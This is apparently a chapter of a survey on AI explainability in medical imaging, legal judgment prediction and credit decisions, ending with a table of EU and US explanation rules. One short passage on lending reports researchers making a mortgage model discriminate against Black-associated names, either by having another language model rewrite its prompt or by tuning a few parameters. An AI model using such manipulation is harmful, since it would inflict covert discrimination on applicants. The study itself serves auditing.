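Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and it can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for abnormalities in a photograph of the back of the eye. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that assigns these grades. At grade 4, the concepts doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant concept had a low one. At grade 1, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, a category of aneurysms more typical of grade 2.

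The network also often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). Kim and colleagues linked this error to the score for HMA. TCAV let the one doctor they consulted describe the problem in medical terms, and she said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

The score doesn't fully explain the error, though. It shows that a step towards HMA raises the logit for grade 1, which by itself would make the network predict grade 1 more often. Mild cases would move to grade 2 only if HMA raised the logit for grade 2 by more. Kim and colleagues did not report that comparison. They also did not change the model to see whether the error went away.

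*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2024) tested TCAV on six abnormalities, using public data. For each abnormality, the study compared 45 photographs that showed it with 20 different sets of 45 that did not, balancing the other abnormalities between the two. TCAV ranked microaneurysms highest at grade 1, where guidelines allow no other abnormality, and new blood vessels highest at grade 4, the only grade at which they occur.

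Grade 2 was the exception, because its top concept was IRMA, a malformation of small vessels that is mainly a sign of grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard rechecked the photographs and found that several labeled grade 2 did contain IRMA. The network had also graded several grade 3 eyes as grade 2. As in the earlier study, the most useful score was one that looked wrong, because the researchers could use it to choose which images to check.

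The scores that looked right are weaker evidence. New blood vessels occur only at grade 4, the most severe grade, so their vector may partly represent "grade 4" itself. It would then score high at that grade however the network recognised it. Storås and Sundgaard also took their scores from a single layer near the output and had not yet asked ophthalmologists whether the explanations were useful.

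### Skin-cancer scores that looked right

Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that detected melanoma with an AUROC of 0.91. They made CAVs for 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as irregular streaks, and for three features that should not affect a diagnosis: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders.

With random comparison images, the classifiers behind the clinical CAVs were right only 50% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using comparison images that lacked the structure in question raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but caused the entanglement described earlier. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels was positively similar to only one other concept, irregular blood vessels.

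Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, because there was no good reason to believe that the vectors represented the labeled concepts. The scores looked convincing nonetheless. Irregular structures raised the logit for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many of the scores agreed across layers, and the scores were similar for both kinds of comparison images. An auditor who saw only these scores could have reported that the network works much as a dermatologist does.

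Rulers were easier to detect, with an accuracy of 80% to 90%, but their effect was no clearer. They appeared to raise the logit for melanoma in one layer and lower it in another, although the classifiers in those layers were almost equally accurate. A hospital worried about rulers would learn more by editing them out of the pictures and checking whether the diagnoses change.

### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

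Heatmaps are much more common in medicine than concept scores. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group did the same to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. It uses gradients to highlight the regions of a convolutional network's late layers that raise the score for a diagnosis.

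On average, Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines was about a quarter worse than the second group's. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, but it did better than the radiologists on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well (AUROC 0.969), but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the researchers concluded such maps are not yet reliable enough to validate decisions about individual patients.

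A heatmap that disagrees with a radiologist may still be faithful if the network used a different part of the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network or the heatmap was at fault.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found a way to separate the two. They asked six open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, whether an X-ray showed a given finding, and kept only correct answers. They then used an image editor to remove the finding from the area that experts had marked. They kept an example only if the model's answer changed after this edit but not after an edit to the rest of the image. This left 3,940 examples in which the marked area demonstrably affected the model's answer.

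The table shows how well some of the methods found that area in three datasets when the models answered directly. Overlap is the area that the method's box and the experts' box share, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Attention heads | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
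| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Covering parts of the image | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

The fairly good results for gradient-weighted attention may overstate its accuracy. Its boxes contained practically all of the marked area in every dataset, probably because they covered most of the picture, and on VinDr-CXR less than 8% of what it highlighted was relevant. Low overlap can also make a method look worse than it is, since a model may need only part of the area that experts marked. But that doesn't account for attention rollout's low overlap, because on ImaGenome only 13% of the area it highlighted fell inside the experts' box.

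MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It covers up named parts of the anatomy, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and reports the part whose removal lowers the probability of the model's answer the most. This gives a radiologist the name of the region as well as a box around it. MedFocus takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, which may account for some of its large lead on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, it was only slightly better than covering arbitrary patches.

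*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Sula, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to improve TransMM, an established method that combines attention with gradients. It strengthens or weakens the attention at each image patch based on which autoencoder features are active there and how they affect the diagnosis. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, this improved one measure of faithfulness by 10.5% to 34.8% and another by 9.7% to 43.0%. These gains are relative to TransMM, so they don't show that the new maps are faithful enough for clinical use.

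No single explanation method is best for vision transformers. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), Grad-CAM produced more precise maps than a form of attention rollout on blood cell images and breast ultrasounds. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that plain attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods designed for transformers.

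### A head that attends to hospital labels

X-rays often have text in a corner, such as a hospital code. If one hospital has more sick patients than another, a network can learn to use this text as a shortcut, and it will fail at a hospital that prints different labels. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for such a shortcut in a transformer with 144 heads. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image. When they painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to it fell in 79% of the images.

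They then removed the head from a version of the model that diagnoses chest diseases. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had attended to the corner and 5.2% of the others. Removing two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Removal therefore changed some diagnoses, but no more often for the images with the suspicious attention than for the rest.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads also carry the information about the text, and that testing a model's outputs cannot reveal the shortcut. The simpler explanation that the text has little effect on the diagnosis fits their results just as well. They first found the head in a model trained on everyday photographs, so it may just respond to sharp contrast. They picked the two additional heads because their attention was concentrated, which doesn't show that those heads respond to text. Painting over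 the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a direct test, but they report only what happened to the attention.

### Whether explanations help clinicians

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. This agreement does not show whether explanations improve the doctors' own diagnoses.

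*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and only eight had a low risk of bias. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses.

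That second figure overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes improvements that came from the AI's prediction. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Three other experiments also measured what explanations add to predictions:

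- Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations compared parts of each image with images from the model's training.
- Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose skin lesions. The explanations named features that dermatologists use and showed where they were.
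- Jabbour and colleagues, in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The explanations were heatmaps.

| Task | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of fetus (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
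| Skin lesions | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Respiratory failure | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |

Wherever the two can be compared, the prediction helped more than the explanation. The gain of 2.8 percentage points for skin lesions was statistically significant, but each dermatologist saw only 16 lesions, so it amounts to less than half a lesion per person. The dermatologists also saw the same images twice, always with the explanations the second time, and some may have improved just because they had another look.

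Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In the ultrasound study, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. Experience may matter, since *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians gained most and experts did not gain significantly.

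Some studies report more impressive results. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that heatmaps raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%. But these radiologists, too, always read the scans without heatmaps first. A heatmap also marks where the model detects a possible tumour, so it is a prediction as well as an explanation.

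Explanations may help less in real clinics than in experiments. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that had tested explanations live, with 45 physicians in an emergency department. Although the model was accurate, the physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing its predictions and heatmaps.

### When the model is wrong

An explanation could be most valuable when the model is wrong, because it might show the clinician why to ignore the prediction. Regulators have called for explanations partly for this reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea by including deliberately biased models.

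The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% when they worked alone. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points when shown without explanations and by 9.1 points when shown with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and explanations could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians did not act on this warning, so a more faithful method would probably not have helped. They may not have known how to read a bright patch over a bone, or may have had no reason to distrust the model.

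Half of the physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's survey also trusted false AI diagnoses, across all the kinds of explanation it covered. In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan's *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 28 health professionals assessed breast cancer cases. When the AI showed a high confidence score, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate.

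Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, and the others found mixed or no effects. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model on 86% of the images that were deliberately misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to prevent this, for instance by setting out contrasting arguments instead of only supporting the model's answer.

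### Validation before explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that hospitals should not rely on explanations to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. A heatmap shows which part of an image a model relied on but not which features it used there, so clinicians tend to assume that it used the ones they would have used. They also cannot tell whether the explanation for a particular patient is correct. Medicine already uses drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. For AI, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend "rigorous internal and external validation", which means testing a model on new patients both at the hospital that supplied the training data and elsewhere.

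The clinician experiments mostly support them. But validation has limits too. Muhumuza and Kalenzi cite studies in which classifiers for pneumonia and COVID-19 had learned peculiarities of individual hospitals instead of signs of disease. Tests at the same hospital would have missed this. Tests at other hospitals could reveal the drop in accuracy but not its cause, and the next hospital might differ from all of them. To repair such a model, developers need to know what it relies on. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for this purpose, so the disagreement is mainly about their use in patient care.

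### Models that are interpretable by design

By contrast, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommended in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that high-stakes decisions use models people can understand directly, which she argued are often just as accurate. She reasoned that if a simple explanation matched a complex model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. So an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, and its reader can't tell which.

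The evidence on accuracy is mixed for medical images. Chanda and colleagues trained a model to recognise the features dermatologists use, and it was right 76.9% of the time on lesions from outside sources, compared with 77.1% for a standard network. Storås and Sundgaard had more trouble with a concept bottleneck model for retinopathy. Only 1,842 photographs had labels for all six abnormalities, whereas they could train the standard network on more than 33,800.

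| Model | Accuracy, all sources | Balanced accuracy, fully labelled source |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, six concepts | 24.8% | 56.0% |
| Bottleneck, four concepts | 71.9% | 51.7% |

Balanced accuracy gives every grade equal weight. The six-concept model did as well as the standard network on photographs like its training images, but it failed on photographs from other sources. The shortage of labels seems a more likely cause of this failure than the bottleneck.

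A doctor can correct the concepts that a bottleneck model predicts, but when Storås and Sundgaard corrected wrong concepts in all the photographs, balanced accuracy rose only from 56.0% to 59.0%. Correcting them only in photographs that the model had misgraded raised it to 69.4%, but in a clinic nobody knows in advance which photographs those are.

Interpretable models may not help their users either. The model in the ultrasound study was interpretable by design, since it made its estimates by comparing parts of images, but its explanations brought no significant improvement. Some clinicians found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model did not work the way they did. A bottleneck model also leaves part of the decision unexplained, because an ordinary network still has to find the abnormalities in the pixels.

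### Auditing a model or explaining one diagnosis

A hospital that audits a model before using it can examine thousands of images, and explanations can be useful to it even if they are often wrong. When a concept score is surprising or an attention map highlights a hospital label, the auditors lose only the time they spend checking it. If they edit the labels out of the images and the diagnoses change, they have found a fault that they can report or repair. The most useful TCAV results in retinopathy also helped to find faults in a model.

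A doctor assessing one patient has a single image, a few minutes and usually no access to the model's internals. TCAV scores describe a whole class, so a high score for HMA at grade 1 doesn't show whether HMA affected this patient's grade. A heatmap describes the patient's image, but the doctor can't check whether it is faithful to the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests giving clinicians the information they need to decide whether to trust, verify or reject a result, including the system's intended use, limitations and uncertainty.

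Software can test some explanations of a single diagnosis immediately. If the network grades a patient's retinopathy as 2, software could remove the suspected aneurysms from the photograph and run the network again. A fall to grade 1 would be good evidence that the grade depended on those spots, if the edit looked natural and changed nothing else. The doctor could then judge from the original photograph whether the spots are aneurysms.

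## Legal and financial uses and their evidence

Courts publish reasons for their decisions, so researchers can compare the passages a model relies on with those lawyers consider important. Much of this research uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated rights such as the right to a fair trial. Its judgments set out the facts in numbered paragraphs. A model predicts the outcome from these paragraphs, and researchers can use its attention weights to identify the passages behind the prediction.

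In a common design, one attention layer weights the words in each passage and another weights the passages. Wang (2026) still uses this design to predict and explain case decisions. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) presents a stricter model that gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1, drops every paragraph that scores 0.5 or less, and predicts from the rest. A dropped paragraph can still influence the prediction indirectly, because two transformer layers mix information between paragraphs before the selection.

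The model predicted which rights the applicant said the state had violated, an easier task than predicting the judgment. In 50 cases, a lawyer marked the paragraphs that supported these claims. For each case, the researchers took the same number of the model's top-ranked paragraphs and checked how many the lawyer had also marked. The best version of the model matched 53.6% on average, compared with 35.1% for a random choice.

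The selected paragraphs held most of the information the model needed. Its F1 score was 70.5 with only those paragraphs as input and 55.9 with only the others. But some of its choices made little legal sense, such as treating mentions of medical examinations as support for claims of torture, even without concrete evidence. The 53.6% figure probably makes the explanations look somewhat worse than they are, since the lawyer noted that a few of the marked paragraphs could be enough to justify a claim.

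### Clues with no legal meaning

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that models predicting the court's judgments can rely on incidental features of its writing. Many cases labelled "no violation" in their data were actually inadmissible, meaning that the court had rejected them on formal grounds without deciding whether there was a violation. The facts of these cases almost always opened with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, information that in other cases was in a section the model didn't see. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the prediction flipped.

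Paragraph numbers also revealed the answer. Without them, the original model's F1 score fell from 81 to 51. The researchers removed the numbers and trained new models to ignore misleading words, the length of the text and the identity of the accused state. They then ranked the paragraphs by their importance to the models, using a gradient method rather than attention weights, and measured how well the top paragraphs matched those chosen by experts.

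| Paragraphs chosen by | Match when predicting any violation | Match when predicting which rights the state violated |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28.2% | 36.7% |
| Original model | 29.7% | 40.1% |
| Corrected model | 34.5% | 46.0% |

The standard errors are about 3 percentage points, so the original model may have done no better than chance. The correction helped, but on the first task it left the F1 score almost unchanged (81.5 instead of 81.2). Two models can predict equally well for different reasons, so predicting well doesn't show that a model relies on legally relevant facts.

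The facts are also an imperfect basis for prediction. Court staff write them during the proceedings and finalise them only after the court has decided, so a model may be detecting traces of the decision in the wording.

### When a lawyer reads the passages

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) first cleaned up the data, because only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labelled as non-violations in one earlier dataset really were non-violations. They then trained a version of BERT for legal texts on new data and extracted passages with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC learns which parts of a text it can hide without changing the prediction. ISR tries several scoring methods, including attention weights, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

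A legal expert read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. ISR's passages neither supported the finding nor gave enough information to reach it in nine cases, and MaRC's had the same problem in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The settings partly explain this, since ISR could choose passages of only five tokens. But MaRC's passages usually failed even though they averaged about 31 tokens, compared with 44 for those chosen by another expert. The evidence is limited to one expert's reading of ten cases, although the failures were clear.

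The researchers also tested whether the passages were faithful to the model. In the table, sufficiency measures how well the passages alone preserve the model's confidence, and comprehensiveness measures how much confidence falls without them. The F1 score was 0.77 with the full text.

| Passages chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 score from the passages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
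| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Attention weights scored no better than chance on the first two measures, but they scored best on the third and in a test that retrained the model after removing the highest-scoring words. So whether attention appears faithful depends on the test, even for a single model. MaRC scored well on the first two measures, but the expert rejected most of its passages. If those scores are right, the model often relied on text that a lawyer would not.

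Some newer systems write out their reasoning instead of marking passages. For *JPO* (2026), three legal experts rated the reasoning steps that models wrote in 800 criminal cases, without knowing which model had written them. Training raised the average score (from 0 to 1) for choosing the right article of law from 0.51 to 0.81, and for the sentence from 0.28 to 0.70. For *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated explanations of predicted outcomes in Indian appeals for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. Such ratings can show that an explanation is good legal writing, but not that it describes how the model reached its prediction.

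### Whether highlighting helps readers

Highlighted passages could still be useful if they helped people work faster or make better decisions. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 61 people. The paper's attention network could predict decisions, but highlighting the text it attended to did not demonstrably make people's own decisions faster or more accurate.

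Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) at Thomson Reuters had better results with a different task, checking model-written summaries of legal documents. Reviewers worked significantly faster with source-text highlights based on attention weights, but not with highlights based on overlapping wording. Reviewers also said they trusted the model more, which is an advantage only if the summaries are right.

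*Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) was a follow-up study in which 206 US law students answered questions about three legal complaints. All of them saw a machine-written summary, and a random half also saw attention highlights. The highlights did not change how much time students spent on each part of a document. In one of the three documents, students with highlights read at a more even pace. The researchers were partly reassured, because lawyers who read only the highlighted text might miss something important.

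Attention highlights may therefore help someone find the source of a summary. None of these experiments studied judges deciding real cases, and the one that measured decision accuracy found no clear benefit.

### Reasons in law and causes in a model

A legal justification consists of a rule, findings of fact, and an argument that the rule applies to those facts. In disputes over domain names, for example, a complainant must prove that the name is confusingly similar to their trademark, that its holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A decision that addresses all three points shows the losing side which findings and arguments went against it.

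A causal account of a model identifies which parts of the input or computation changed the output. The word "represented" helped cause some predictions, but no court could give it as a reason. Conversely, a paragraph may be legally decisive yet make no difference to the model because other words already predict the outcome.

Predicting a ruling is also different from justifying it. If a court often rules against a certain state, the state's name helps predict the next ruling, but it is not a reason to rule against that state again. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a prediction would therefore not justify the ruling.

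Branting (2020) warns that explanations produced after the fact, such as those from LIME, may violate due process by misleading people about the actual basis of a decision. A well-written legal argument can mislead in the same way if the model didn't use it to reach its decision. A judge can adopt the argument after checking it independently, but it then serves as the judge's justification, not as an explanation of the model.

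Mumford and colleagues describe a design in which a language model reads the case and decides which legal factors are present, and a separate system of explicit rules derives the outcome from those factors. The rules both justify and cause the final step. Attention weights link each factor to facts in the case, so the usual doubts about attention still apply to the first step.

### Attention heads and fair lending

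Lenders can use language models to search customers' complaints for possible violations of the law. Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, investigated how GPT-2 Small might do this. The researchers worked at Discover Financial Services, a US lender, but used invented complaints instead of customer data. In one, a customer says the lender refused them a payment plan because they were on unemployment benefits. The model gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No" when asked whether each of eight complaints was an example of a violation. But "Yes" was the right answer for all eight, so a model that always answered "Yes" would have done just as well.

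In a second test, the correct answer was "Yes" for some prompts and "No" for others. In one version of each prompt, a man with a credit score of 600 qualified for $80,000, while a woman with the same income and a score of 800 qualified for $40,000. In the other version, a second man replaced the woman. When asked whether this was gender discrimination, the model answered correctly for all four pairs, but by small margins. When only "Yes" and "No" were counted, the probability of "Yes" was 50% to 54% with the woman and 45% to 48% without her.

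Golgoon and colleagues patched activations from the first version into the second to find the heads responsible. One of the most important heads mattered mainly for what it copied rather than which tokens it attended to, so an attention map would not have revealed its role. Another head counted against "Yes" in the first test and for it in the second, although the two tests used different methods.

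The patching experiment can't show that any of these heads detect discrimination. They may only carry the information that one applicant is a woman. Adding prompts where a man and a woman have the same credit score and get the same loan would help distinguish between these explanations. The study demonstrates a method, but it used only four pairs and the margins were narrow, so a compliance department couldn't rely on its results.

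### Concepts in financial language models

More recent studies of financial language models often use sparse autoencoders. In the Barclays paper *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat (2025) applies interpretability methods to trading, sentiment, bias and hallucinations, but notes that financial firms have not yet widely adopted them.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, sorted the 131,072 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and kept 7,278 that matched one of 46 financial topics. When they steered the model towards "derivatives" and asked for three financial concepts, it gave words such as "option" and "straddle". The model's own explanations of its forecasts did not match the features that contributed to those forecasts.

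They also compared two ways of making the model more averse to risk: telling it to be cautious, and steering it by strengthening a "risk aversion" feature. The instruction changed many unrelated features as well. This comparison is biased towards steering, because it measures side effects in the same features that steering adjusts one at a time. A test in which the model chose between two equally risky projects, one worth more than the other, is better evidence. An investor should choose the more valuable project however cautious they are. The steered model always did, but the instructed model eventually chose the worse project as the instructions to be cautious were made stronger.

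In another experiment, Chen and colleagues weakened a feature for positive sentiment while the model classified company news. The model then classified fewer items as positive, and the items it still classified as positive were followed by larger gains in share prices. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a trading strategy based on these classifications rose from 4.24 to 4.51. This is evidence that the feature affects sentiment judgments, but it doesn't show that a feature can be used to explain a particular classification to a customer.

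Features that predict well can also be hard to interpret. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) used features to predict whether companies' earnings would differ from expectations. The most useful ones included features for finance and sentiment, but also for medical terms and urban development. The paper describes all of them as relevant to company earnings. Some may only identify a company's industry, but we can't tell from the labels alone.

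For lending, the most direct evidence is still the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but don't speak for it. They tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In both models, race affected decisions more in one direction than in the other, but the stronger direction in one was the weaker direction in the other. A bank therefore can't assume that a finding about one model holds for another.

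They also found two ways to make a model biased without steering it. In one, another language model kept rewriting the prompt until the lending model discriminated against applicants with Black-associated names, although the prompt never openly asked for this. In the other, they trained fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. A bank that edits its model's prompt after an audit should therefore audit the model again.

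### Why credit models use Shapley values

Most credit decisions don't depend on a language model reading an application. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually perform worse than established credit models on tables of data. These tables record facts such as each applicant's income and existing debt, and the usual models for them are regressions or large collections of decision trees, neither of which has attention weights. A tree also has no layer of activations in which to find a CAV, and no useful gradients, because a tiny change in income normally leaves its output unchanged.

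The columns already have names that people understand, so the main question is how much each one contributed. Shapley values answer it by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant. Starting from the reference, one changes the facts to the applicant's one at a time and records how the score moves. Because the order can matter, the Shapley value of a fact is its average effect over all possible orders:

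$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ facts, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when the facts in $S$ are the applicant's and the rest are the reference applicant's. The values add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's score. Fast algorithms exist for tree models, which is another reason for their popularity in credit.

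Concept methods add little when a concept such as income is already a column in the data. They could be more useful for text, or for a neural network that combines columns into a concept such as "financial stress". Tripathy and Buckmann cite proposals for hybrid systems, in which a language model extracts information from documents and a standard model makes the decision. In such a system, Shapley values could show that a "text risk" score lowered Thompson's result, and a concept vector could help an engineer check whether that score contains information about ethnicity.

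### One refused loan

The following invented example compares these explanations. Suppose that the bank's language model, whatever happens inside it, scores applications according to this formula and approves those with a positive score:

$$\text{score}=0.02\,(C-600)+0.02\,(I-L)-J\times E$$

$C$ is the credit score, and $I$ and $L$ are the income and the loan in thousands of dollars. $J$ is 1 for a janitor and $E$ is 1 for someone described as Caucasian, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term represents a suspicion of fraud and applies only to Caucasian janitors. With a credit score of 567, an income of $156,564 and a loan of $115,486, Thompson gets −0.66 + 0.82 − 1 = −0.84, so the model denies the loan.

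An attention map that shaded "janitor" darkest would point Thompson to a real cause, but it would not show that the job mattered only in combination with his ethnicity, nor would it show what he could do about it.

Suppose the model stores $J$ and $E$ as separate numbers and the bank calculates a TCAV score for "Caucasian". A small step towards that concept lowers an applicant's score by $J$ times the size of the step, so it makes denial more likely only for janitors. If 5 of every 100 denied applicants are janitors, the TCAV score for denial is 0.05. An auditor might conclude that ethnicity hardly ever counts against applicants, which would be true for most of them but not for Thompson.

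The reference applicant for the Shapley values is an African American accountant with a credit score of 650, an income of $120,000 and a loan of $80,000. This applicant scores 1.80.

| Fact about Thompson | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Credit score | −1.66 |
| Income | +0.73 |
| Size of loan | −0.71 |
| Job | −0.50 |
| Ethnicity | −0.50 |
| **Total difference from the reference** | **−2.64** |

Job and ethnicity share the penalty equally because it applies only when both have changed. The credit score ranks first, even though changing his ethnicity alone would have got Thompson the loan. The scores also depend on the reference applicant. If that were a Caucasian accountant, Thompson's job would receive the whole −1 and his ethnicity 0, and the discrimination would not appear in the explanation at all. Lenders can average over many reference applicants, but they still have to choose which ones.

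A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. Each row of the next table changes only one fact.

| The bank would have approved the loan if | What Thompson could do |
|---|---|
| His income were $198,500 | Probably nothing soon |
| The loan were $73,500 | Ask for less |
| His credit score were 609 | Pay down debts or correct errors in his credit record |
| He were an accountant | Nothing practical, but he could question why it matters |
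| The file described him as African American | Complain of discrimination |

All five statements are true, and the bank can check them by running the model again. If the model's answers are partly random, the bank has to run each version several times. It should also test the exact change it reports, because a real model might score high pay as suspicious for a janitor, and raising Thompson's income to $198,500 could then make the result worse.

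For Thompson, the counterfactuals are the most useful of these explanations, because they concern his own application and some of them give him a target. But Golgoon and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Tripathy and Buckmann all studied models rather than applicants, so we can't learn from their work whether applicants would understand such explanations or benefit from them. The bank also chooses which counterfactuals to report. If it mentions only the credit score, Thompson may spend a year improving it without learning that changing a single word in his file would have altered the decision.

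## What the rules on explanation require

Where Thompson applies determines whether the bank may leave out the reasons that would help him most. In Ohio, US federal law entitles him to the principal reasons for the refusal. In Vienna, he could ask which of his data the bank's software used and how. None of the main rules in either place requires an attention map, a concept score or any other particular method of explanation.

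The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law, Regulation B implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the FDA is the US regulator of medical devices.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | When | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person about whom software alone made a serious decision | On request, normally within a month | The logic involved, in concise and plain language |
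| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | With the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Instructions that help it interpret and use the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | On request, with no fixed deadline | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, in no fixed form |
| Regulation B | An applicant refused credit | Within 30 days of a complete application | Specific reasons in writing, or notice of the right to them |
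| FDA recommendations | Mainly doctors and other users of a device | Before and during use | Purpose, performance, limits and, where available, logic |

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

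When one company calculates a credit score and another acts on it, each could try to avoid these duties. The scoring company could claim that it made no decision, and the lender could claim that it didn't know how the score worked. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the first argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. The court did not decide how much the agency has to explain.

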